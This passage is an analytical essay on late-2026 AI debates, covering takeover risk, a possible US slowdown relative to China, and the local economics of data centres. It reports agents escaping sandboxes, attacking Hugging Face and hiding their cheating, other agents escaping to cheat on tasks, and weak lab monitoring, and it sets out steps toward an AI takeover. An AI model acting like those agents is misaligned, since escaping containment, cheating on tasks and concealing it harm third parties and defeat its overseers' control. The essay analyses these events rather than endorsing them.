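The investigation also had limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do it and confined them to the events of 7 to 13 July. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their main evidence for why individual agents joined in was the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. A model's written reasoning may leave out or misstate what drives its behaviour, so the findings about motives are less certain than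 the count of agents. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders can less easily judge how far the instructions encouraged what followed.

Yann LeCun, who once led AI research at Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, explains such incidents more simply, as leaks in sandboxes, the closed test environments meant to keep an agent away from the outside world (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He is partly right, since OpenAI has been working after the incidents to isolate models in testing from the internet, and it admits that they ran without the safeguards on its public products.

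But a leak explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them then attacked another company and tried to cover up their cheating. LeCun's explanation would be enough if better sandboxes could reliably hold much more capable agents, but nobody has shown that they can.

The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating the intentions of their developers or users, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. These cases support Amodei's claim that the problem went beyond one company, though OpenAI was careless.

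### Why METR thought the risk was low

Amodei's other worry was recursive self-improvement. His essay gives no figure for it, but Anthropic published one the same month in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

That is at least a 26-fold rise in six months, or a doubling about every five and a half weeks. It cannot continue for long, since two more doublings would take the share past 100 per cent. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. The share also doesn't measure speed. With Claude leading a quarter of the projects, research might be going much faster, or staff might just have handed over the quarter that was easiest to hand over. The figure makes it credible that AI is taking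 on a large part of AI research, but it doesn't establish how soon, if ever, the people supervising that research will lose control of it.

The most useful evidence for Trump's side came from METR, a group that takes the danger seriously and had inspected the worst incident so far. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

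METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

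Limited capability protects against an AI takeover only while it lasts, and every frontier AI company is working to make its systems more capable. Suppose a bank has never lost money to burglars because no burglar in town knows how to open a safe. The bank is secure today, but it will stop being secure as soon as the burglars learn, so it has a reason to improve its locks before then.

The review was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covered one company's models as of July 2026. It cannot support Trump's statement that AI "will not be taking over", which is about the future.

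### From today's incidents to a takeover

No test of today's models can prove whether a later one will take over. At least four things would have to happen to get from the Hugging Face attack to a takeover. Companies would have to build systems far more capable than those of 2026, and those systems would have to pursue aims their developers did not intend. The systems would then have to get past people's efforts to contain them, and people would have to fail to regain control.

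The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of research suggests that capability could keep rising quickly. The July incident and METR's other cases show that unintended aims are common in current models, and that one developer temporarily failed to contain its agents. It is still unclear whether misalignment will get better or worse as models improve, because companies are also learning to reduce it. There is almost no evidence on whether people could regain control, because no AI system has taken control of anything large enough to test this.

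Small differences of opinion about each step add up. Someone who gives each one a 60 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, ends up with about 13 per cent for the whole sequence. Someone who says 30 per cent each time ends up below 1 per cent. The first of these people sounds like an alarmist and the second sounds like a sceptic, yet they may have read the same incident reports and differ only on questions that nobody can answer yet. (The numbers are an illustration. Neither set comes from a study.)

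Trump's claim that a takeover "will not" happen is harder to justify than a warning that it might. The warning is justified if the risk is too large to ignore, but his claim is justified only if at least one of the steps is close to impossible, and he did not say which one. "Common sense about AI" is not an argument for this. Other sceptics do give real arguments, such as that language models will never become capable enough or that people can always switch them off.

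So the premise that AI will not take over is unproven, though it may well be true. METR's review supports it for one company's models in the summer of 2026, and many knowledgeable people expect it to stay true. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one of them.

### Burry on hype before a share sale

Whether the people warning of an AI takeover are lying is a separate question, and several critics have suggested motives for them to do so. Michael Burry alleged the most purely commercial one when he argued on X, on the Sunday night before the call, that AI companies were hyping panic. Griffing (2026), in *'Big Short' Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, noted that his post echoed Trump's talk of a hoax.

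Burry called the companies' talk of slowing down "self-serving" and gave four reasons. *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026) quotes them in full. First, he said that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not AI and will not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), so there is "nothing AI to slow down". Second, he said that competitors are catching up and a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Third, he argued that companies about to sell shares need hype, and that "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is hype. Fourth, he suspected that the companies wanted an excuse for growth that was slowing anyway, at a time when their share sales looked likely to slip.

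The motive he describes did exist. Convincing investors that a product could overpower humanity also convinces them that it is powerful. NDTV reported in June that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and that investors had valued it at $965 billion.

His account of how the trick works is less convincing. American technology shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, so if the warnings were meant to excite investors, they were a strange way to do it. Anthropic's own shares were not yet on the market, so the essay's effect on them could not be observed, but a slump across the sector is rarely good news for a company hoping to join it. Burry could reply that the essay was meant to lower expectations, as his last point suggests, in which case it was not hype. A company might want to raise expectations at one time and lower them at another, but together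 the two explanations would fit almost any reaction, which makes them hard to test.

The claim about slowing growth has also held up poorly. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in the six months before Burry wrote. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Burry's point about AGI matters less than it seems to, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to meet his definition of "AI" to do so, and neither would a swarm that built the botnet Amodei fears.

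Burry's argument about incumbents is stronger. A limit on how fast every company can develop AI does help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, and Anthropic was near the front in September. That is a reason to scrutinize who writes the limit, as Karpf argued, but it has little bearing on whether a limit is needed.

### LeCun and the alarm of 2019

According to Slashdot, LeCun criticized Amodei's record, writing that Amodei had already called GPT-2 "too dangerous to open source" in 2019. LeCun added that he made fun of the claim then and that everyone should now.

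GPT-2 was an early language model from OpenAI, where Amodei worked before he co-founded Anthropic. It was far less capable than today's models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version at first. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That history should count against Amodei, because a forecaster who has overestimated a danger before may be doing it again. But in 2019 OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam, not that the model would take over. LeCun has shown that Amodei's old employer was too cautious about human misuse of a weak model. That is some evidence about Amodei's judgement, but weaker evidence about whether agents that have already attacked another company are dangerous.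 Amodei also has not raised the same alarm about every model since, and he now says that slowing down made little sense as late as 2023.

LeCun has also changed what he accuses Amodei of. On 1 October, Forlini reported that LeCun considered Amodei "deluded". According to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), LeCun wrote on X in November that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had been to hype the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". (Anyone can download and run an open model's trained parameters.) Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

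If LeCun was right in October that Amodei is deluded, then Amodei believes his own warnings, and they are a sincere false alarm rather than a hoax. Only the November accusation would support Trump's claim. Both accusations could be partly true, since people sometimes talk themselves into beliefs that suit them, but self-deception isn't a hoax because it isn't deliberate.

In November LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a company has released a model's parameters, nobody can monitor how people use the model or take it back. That is correct, whatever Amodei hoped to gain by saying it. Their disagreement is over whether it justifies restricting open models.

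### Gebru on the harms already here

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2020, thinks talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. According to Slashdot, she told Wired that AI companies stoke the fear to avoid discussing "actual harms, like autonomous weapons".

Soon after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she developed the argument in a 1 October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said Musk, Altman and Amodei should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but instead market them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She thinks they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Her term for this is "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control over the rules that are supposed to control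 it (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

A real danger can also be a distraction. Politicians may talk about a real but distant war to avoid talking about a failing hospital. Gebru also says that claims of existential risk are overblown, but even if the risk of a takeover were several per cent, she could still be right that the fear of it gets too much attention compared with other harms.

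The July attack is also an example of what she wants people to discuss, because faulty, unreliable software caused trouble for a third party. Someone who cares only about present harms and someone who fears a takeover could both want OpenAI to answer for the attack and outsiders to investigate the next one.

Her suspicion about liability fits only some of the facts. House Speaker Johnson wanted the industry to take the lead on safety, which is close to the self-policing she describes. But by November Amodei was publicly asking for binding law that would leave companies open to lawsuits, the opposite of the request she attributes to him. A cynic can fairly reply that essays are easy to write and that a company's lobbying matters more, but his public request is still some evidence against her suspicion.

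The three critics are awkward allies for Trump. Gebru wants the companies held to account, but Trump scoffs at regulating them. Burry thinks AI shares are a bubble, while Trump told Huang that AI is "bigger than the internet". LeCun's view is closest to Trump's, but even he treated Amodei as mistaken rather than dishonest for part of the autumn.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Huang had made a similar remark about alarm over cybersecurity a few days before the call. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he told a Goldman Sachs conference, according to Scribner. The people raising these alarms do profit if they are believed, but it doesn't follow that they should be disbelieved.

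A financial motive gives a person a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. This makes their word weaker evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it. If an umbrella seller predicts rain every morning, his predictions give no information about the weather, so they are no reason to expect sun.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose you put the chance of a serious danger at 10 per cent before anyone has spoken. An honest expert would warn you 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 30 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it were not. That expert's warning would raise your estimate to 25 per cent. A chief executive who would warn you 90 per cent of the time in either case, because warnings help to sell shares, would leave your estimate at 10 per cent. His motive makes his warning useless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely. To go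 below 10 per cent, you would need a reason to think he warns more often when there is no danger, and none of the critics offers one.

Distrusting Amodei also does not weaken the evidence that does not depend on him. Even without his essay, there are still the 1,200 agents, the 70,000 messages and OpenAI's admission that it did not know. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prefer that none of this had happened. A sceptic may reasonably give much less weight to Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research, because it comes from the company alone and flatters its product.

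The critics also have interests at stake, so motives can't settle the matter. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) described Burry's bet ten months before his post. By October 2026 he was hoping for a market crash that would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). LeCun chairs an AI company, Trump had promised the country an AI boom, and Huang sells the chips for it. All of them may still be right, and their arguments, like Amodei's, have to be judged on their merits.

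### Whether the people who warn believe it

Sincerity is easiest to judge when the speaker gives something up to make a warning. Posting on X, as Musk did, takes almost no sacrifice, but Coxon gave up his job at a company that was preparing to sell shares at an enormous valuation. People resign for mixed reasons, and a resignation can bring fame, but someone is less likely to give up such a job for a story they know to be false. The Straits Times reports that Huang himself said companies should take whistleblowers seriously, which would be odd advice if he believed they were taking part in a hoax.

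OpenAI's partial halt to training in August was costly too. Outsiders who suspected the company of hiding a failed run could be right, but safety is at least as good an explanation, because OpenAI had a documented break-in to respond to.

The number of people involved also counts against a deliberate deception. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the July letter on pacing. If their leaders had invented the danger, most of those employees would have to be either complicit or fooled by a false story about systems they build every day. It is much more plausible that they are sincerely worried. They could all be mistaken, because people who work together tend to share one another's fears, but that would make the fear a false alarm rather than a hoax.

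*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported, without giving a number, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said that training should stop. This disagreement is a sign of sincerity, although Burry would see the warnings as marketing, since calling a model too powerful to sell helps to advertise the next one. People following a script would be more likely to agree on whether the company should stop work.

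Warnings also come from people with no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the basic work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it. Another speaker at the event, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia covered the event in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (November 2026).

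Hinton may be wrong. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with him for their work on neural networks, thinks this kind of fear is baseless. But Burry's explanation does not apply to Hinton, who has no share sale coming, and neither does LeCun's complaint about GPT-2. Two people who know the subject that well most likely disagree this much because the question is hard.

The claim that the people warning of a takeover don't believe their own warnings is therefore the weakest of Trump's three premises. Some of them surely gain from the alarm, and a few may exaggerate the danger. But there is no sign that they privately think it is false, such as a leaked memo or a former employee describing how the company made it up. The employees who have left and spoken out complain that the companies take the danger too lightly. Only weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had published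 its finding that the risk from its own models was low. A company trying to frighten the public with an invented threat would have had no reason to do that.

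## Whether an American slowdown would help China

On the phone, Trump said that China might be among those who gained from the pushback against AI. The day before, during his weekend trip to Ireland, a reporter had asked him whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed, without saying what, and thought that winning would help to deal with the risks.

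The argument is that American companies would slow down and Chinese companies would not, that the American lead is small enough to lose this way, and that losing it would be worse than the risks of going fast. All three claims must be true for the conclusion to follow. If Chinese companies slowed down too, or if America were ten years ahead, a slowdown would do America little harm. This is a much better argument than the claim about a hoax, and Amodei accepts a good part of it.

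### "China could not be happier"

Trump's best-known remark about China and AI predates the dispute over slowing down. On 31 August, 12 days before Amodei's essay, he wrote on Truth Social that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'*. He was talking about towns that refuse data centres. *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (Weiss, 2026) reports that by 14 September he was making the same charge against critics of AI in general.

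China can benefit from a campaign without being behind it. Trump's statements about China's involvement have shifted. On 4 June, when asked whether he was concerned that China was funding the movement against data centres, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it" (Prokerala, *Trump dismisses concerns on China backing opposition to data centre projects*). Later, on a visit to California, he accused China of spending vast amounts of money to stall American construction (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Trump claims China is fuelling resistance to AI data centres*).

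There is some evidence of Chinese involvement. In June, industry groups said they had tracked many social media messages against data centres that they believed came from bots, and they blamed China, its proxies and other countries (Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026)). That month, House Republicans cited two think-tank reports when they asked the administration to investigate.

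The most specific evidence came in late August from Musk's social network X, whose safety team identified 200,000 accounts it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in ways that could manipulate the debate. Musk also builds data centres, so X had some interest in blaming foreigners, but the number is small enough to be believable.

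Somebody in China probably did try to stir up opposition, but it is much less likely that they created it. 凤凰网's *特朗普：你们再反对建数据中心，中国要高兴死了* (2026), a Chinese portal article that rejects the accusations, cites an Annenberg survey in which 61 per cent of Americans, including 54 per cent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their own community. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance attributed perhaps 99 per cent of the backlash to rising local energy prices. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania blamed China, but six in ten likely voters in his state opposed building data centres for AI, according to The Inquirer (2026). Two hundred accounts could hardly have persuaded that many people. Fortune (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks blaming China is politically useful to Trump because AI has begun to divide his supporters.

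All this evidence is about data centres, and none of it suggests that China was involved in the call to slow down, which came from well-known American executives and their employees. Amodei is especially unlikely to be acting for Beijing, because he wants to keep the export controls that limit which chips American companies may sell to China. That leaves the claim that a slowdown would benefit China, whoever proposed it.

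### How far ahead America is

AI Futures estimated in the summer that American companies' "raw capabilities lead" over Chinese ones was about four to eight months. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter post on whether the United States could slow down alone, also describes Chinese models as only months behind. Comparisons of released models miss whatever American companies keep to themselves, and by November Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back a lot, so their real lead may have been longer.

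The gap in compute is far wider. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use energy less efficiently.

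That estimate compares two sites rather than two countries. Anthropic gives a broader comparison in a policy paper, where it argues that democracies should defend their lead in compute. The Decoder reports that the paper cites an analysis putting Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic was arguing for a policy and could choose figures that suited its case, but Epoch AI's estimate supports the same conclusion.

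Chinese companies are only months behind American ones despite having so little compute. Anthropic says this is partly because they use smuggled chips and rent American computing power in data centres abroad. They also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The mtslive post adds that Chinese researchers are very good, and that American companies have adopted several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered.

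A company can reach second place with fairly little compute by copying the leader, but it would probably need much more to take the lead, because it would have nobody to copy. Compute will also matter more if AI systems take over more of the research, since every automated researcher has to run on chips. So the gap in months between American and Chinese models may understate America's advantage. But America's lead in chips depends partly on what the US government lets Nvidia sell to China.

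### How long a lead lasts

Suppose Chinese companies can do today what American companies could do *L* months ago, and both are improving at the same pace. Suppose American progress then slows to a fraction *r* of that pace, while China's stays the same. Each month, Chinese companies make one month's worth of progress at the old pace and American companies make *r* months' worth, so the American lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months. It is gone after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. If American companies slowed to half their former pace, a six-month lead would last 6/(1 − 0.5), or 12 months.

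| Lead at the start | Three-quarters pace | Half pace | Quarter pace | Complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | about 5 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | about 11 months | 8 months |

American companies can delay dangerous capabilities by at most the length of their lead before China catches up, whether they slow down or halt. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is the same. After a year at half pace, the companies would have made six months' worth of progress and would be six months behind their old schedule. Halting for six months would put them equally far behind.

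Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). He also hopes to delay critical capabilities by "even an extra year or two", but a lead of four to eight months would not allow a delay that long.

His position was easier to defend when he assumed a longer lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he supposed that America was two years ahead and could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. A quarter of its current lead would give it one or two months for that work.

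How much American companies would slow down also depends on what the government or the industry asks of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete proposals for AI safety would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. If rules slowed American progress by 2 per cent, a six-month lead would take 25 years to disappear. Trump's argument therefore has real force against the kind of pacing Amodei wants, which could cut the rate of progress by half or more, but almost none against safety testing or embedded evaluators.

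The calculation treats the lead as a single number and assumes that Chinese companies will neither speed up with better chips nor steal American models. It also assumes steady progress, but if AI is speeding up its own development, a six-month lead will mean a much bigger gap in ability next year than it does today. Finally, it assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American releases, which is probably false.

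### What China would copy if America slowed down

AI Futures thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the American lead is four to eight months, the formula gives a catch-up time of the same length. For China to take about a year instead, its progress would have to slow to between a third and two-thirds of its present pace once it had nothing new to copy.

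At the middle of that range, an American halt would cut China's pace in half. If a partial slowdown has a proportionate effect, Chinese companies would go at three-quarters pace when American ones went at half pace. The gap would then close by a quarter of a month each month, and a six-month lead would last two years instead of one. By the end of that time, American companies would be a year behind their old schedule, which just reaches the lower end of what Amodei asked for. AI Futures also concludes that America could gain at most about a year on its own.

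People sometimes argue both that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese companies get ahead by copying American models. The mtslive post points out that these claims are in tension, because a company that depends on copying cannot easily overtake the company it copies. The post describes its argument as speculation without much empirical grounding, and calls for research measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Nobody has a good figure for this, although the dispute about China depends heavily on it.

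The effect on China depends partly on the kind of slowdown. If American companies train more slowly but release everything they build, Chinese companies can still copy the best American models. If they instead delay releases, Chinese companies have less to copy, but the risk inside American labs stays much the same.

The risk of theft also makes speed less valuable. AI Futures says American companies are far from able to keep out hackers working for a government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. It thinks companies that slowed work on capabilities while rushing to improve security might end up with a larger lead. This is plausible, but only if they spend the time on security.

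### Whether China would slow down too

Trump assumed that Chinese companies would keep going. They have an obvious reason to, since they are behind, and no agreement obliges them to stop. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two contributors to the legal site Lawfare, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It also argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

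AI Futures is a little more hopeful, suggesting that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. If China didn't follow and was about to become dominant, American companies could speed up again. This weakens Trump's argument, because it means a slowdown could be reversed. But someone would have to notice in time that China was catching up, and Chinese companies could hide their best models, as American companies do.

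Trump's argument also assumes that China's pace is fixed, when it may depend partly on what Washington offers. On 26 September, after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He may have meant only that America should not share its technology, which would still allow both countries to agree to limits. But he also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and China is unlikely to slow down alone.

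His claim that America is "leading by a lot" weakens the rest of his case, because a large lead is a reason to think that America could slow down for a while without losing it. To argue that it couldn't, he would have to say that the lead is small or could disappear quickly.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Amodei agrees with Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard quotes his two reasons. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The phrase "carefully preventing" overstates American companies' care, given the July attack on Hugging Face, but the military concern doesn't depend on how careful they are.

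Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on teaching and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague to show what would go wrong. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and uses AI in more of its factories. He thinks what matters is a specific advantage, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. This is a good objection to "whoever wins AI wins", because neither Trump nor Amodei says how many months ahead a country must be, or at what, to dominate anyone.

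He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. The two worries are compatible, because nobody knows yet whether people will be able to control very capable AI. If they can, it matters a great deal who has it, and this is the only case Trump's slogan covers. Otherwise, the country that builds it first wins nothing and is in the same trouble as its rival.

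AI Futures gives an illustrative example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible takeover, and careful regulation could cut this to about 40 per cent while keeping America ahead of China. The group is much more worried than most people. With odds like these, even someone whose greatest fear is Chinese dominance should want to slow down, but someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1 per cent could reasonably prefer to keep America's whole lead.

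Trump puts the risk of an AI takeover at zero. If a takeover is a hoax, slowing down has few benefits to justify losing any of the lead, and his conclusion follows easily. His argument about China therefore depends on the takeover being a hoax, or at least on the risk being very small, and he gave no good reason to believe either.

Rapid American progress may itself provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Both this warning and the belief that a large American lead would restrain Chinese leaders are guesses about how those leaders would react.

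### Amodei's answer

Amodei calls China the toughest dilemma for his plan. He argues in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If the leading American companies slow down together, none of them loses ground to another, but they could still lose ground to companies in China.

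He relies on export controls for that. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. If American companies go at half pace and the controls also cut China's pace in half, the lead never shrinks. This answers Trump, because it shows that America can slow down without falling behind. But it requires the controls to work very well, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite them.

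Amodei repeated the position in November, when he called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Those aims are hard to combine because controls that keep China behind give it a reason to refuse the kind of deal that Goldstein and Salib describe, although the US could also bargain by offering to relax them. In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

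### What the two governments agreed

The two governments were already talking. After the September summit in Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The White House included the incident channel in a fact sheet, and Amodei applauds the channel in his November essay.

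Such a channel could help if a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company. Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack, and a quick call could correct the mistake. But American officials would first have to know what had happened, and in July OpenAI took 12 days to find out that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. The channel also does not slow anyone's AI development.

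Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

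A spoken promise can still have some value, since each leader may want to keep the other's trust. But without a written text, the two sides can later disagree about what they promised. For example, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

Nothing either government announced in September or November limits how fast companies develop AI, so Trump's assumption that Chinese companies would keep going was still reasonable in early December. A deal to limit the pace of development would be harder to reach than a deal on a hotline, because each side would need to check what the other was training in its data centres. AI Futures thinks such a deal could provide years, potentially decades, of extra time.

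## Whether data centres make communities wealthy

When Trump moved on from the "hoax" to data centres, he was answering different critics. The people who fight data centres at county meetings mostly complain about power bills, water, noise and land. Many also resent the secrecy of the deals, in which elected officials often sign nondisclosure agreements, according to NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026). Even an admiring article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, mentions the constant low hum of rooftop cooling equipment and the diesel backup generators that pound for a few hours a month.

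These complaints have local remedies. Liquid cooling is much quieter and adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a data centre, and a county can require data centres to be built farther from homes. A neighbour who gets both may be satisfied, however fast AI improves. Amodei's embedded evaluators would not reduce the noise, and democracies need sites for data centres if they are to keep the lead in compute that Anthropic wants for them.

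Opposition to data centres overlaps with opposition to AI itself. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NPR that the backlash also reflects fears that AI will take people's jobs or eliminate humanity.

If enough places refuse data centres, AI companies will have less compute and capabilities will grow more slowly, whether or not anyone intended that. But refusing data centres is a poor way to control the pace of frontier AI, because a ban on new buildings limits the chips that monitor a model for misbehaviour as much as the chips that train a more capable one. Companies can also build in the next county, so refusals reduce total compute only if they are widespread. City Journal puts American spending on data-centre construction at about $425 billion in 2025, nearly 1.5 per cent of the economy.

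If refusals became that widespread, they would reduce America's large advantage over China in compute. Trump's remark that China "could not be happier" is therefore a stronger argument against towns that refuse data centres than against Amodei.

### Jobs

A finished data centre needs few workers. City Journal cites an estimate that the average site has about 50 employees. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment if they invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, or $3 million per job, according to SEJ's *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*.

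Construction employs many more people and pays well. An official of the electricians' union told City Journal that data centres were creating "six-figure blue-collar jobs" in Northern Virginia. But these jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new data centres.

Headline estimates of employment are often much larger because of the usual method for calculating them, which *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains. Analysts count the direct jobs in building and running the site, then apply multipliers to the project's spending to add jobs at its suppliers and jobs supported by all these workers' spending. The result is a gross figure, which doesn't subtract the work that electricians and others on the project would have found elsewhere.

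*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) summarises two studies of employment in places that got a data centre, one by Yue and Zeng and the other by Alvarez and colleagues. They found that total private employment rose by 3.5 to 5 per cent over five to six years in counties that received their first large facility. In a county with 40,000 private jobs, that would be 1,400 to 2,000 more jobs, far more than one site employs. Construction probably explains part of the difference, and later data centres may explain some of it too. Companies may also pick counties that were about to grow anyway, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the studies ruled this out.

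The paper concludes that the benefits depend heavily on how dense the local economy already is and on whether several facilities cluster together. A remote county with a single data centre should expect much less.

### Electricity prices

Power bills are a central complaint about data centres, and Trump's White House responded in March 2026 with a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", which seven large technology companies signed. But Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centres modestly lowered average American electricity prices between 2015 and 2024.

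A power grid has large fixed costs, such as its lines and power stations, and a big new customer spreads them over more units of electricity. The average price falls as long as supplying the extra demand costs less per unit than the existing average.

Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. The three economists therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. That length helps predict where data centres were built, but they argue that it doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices after accounting for population and GDP. They estimate that household electricity prices fall by about 0.4 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in data-centre capacity. By that estimate, the average household's electricity was about 6 per cent cheaper in 2024 than it would have been without the growth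 in data centres since 2019.

The highway plan only weakly predicts where data centres are, although a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price rise. The period studied is a bigger limitation. Data centres used about 4.5 per cent of American electricity in 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 9 to 17 per cent. If companies can't build power stations and lines fast enough, data centres will compete with households for scarce electricity, which Watten and colleagues warn could reverse the effect. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, so confirmation from elsewhere would help.

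However, *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* lists higher electricity prices among the effects that researchers have found. The findings may differ because Watten and colleagues studied state averages, while other researchers looked at the places where data centres are built. A resident who blames data centres for a high bill in 2026 could be right even if data centres made power cheaper for most Americans up to 2024.

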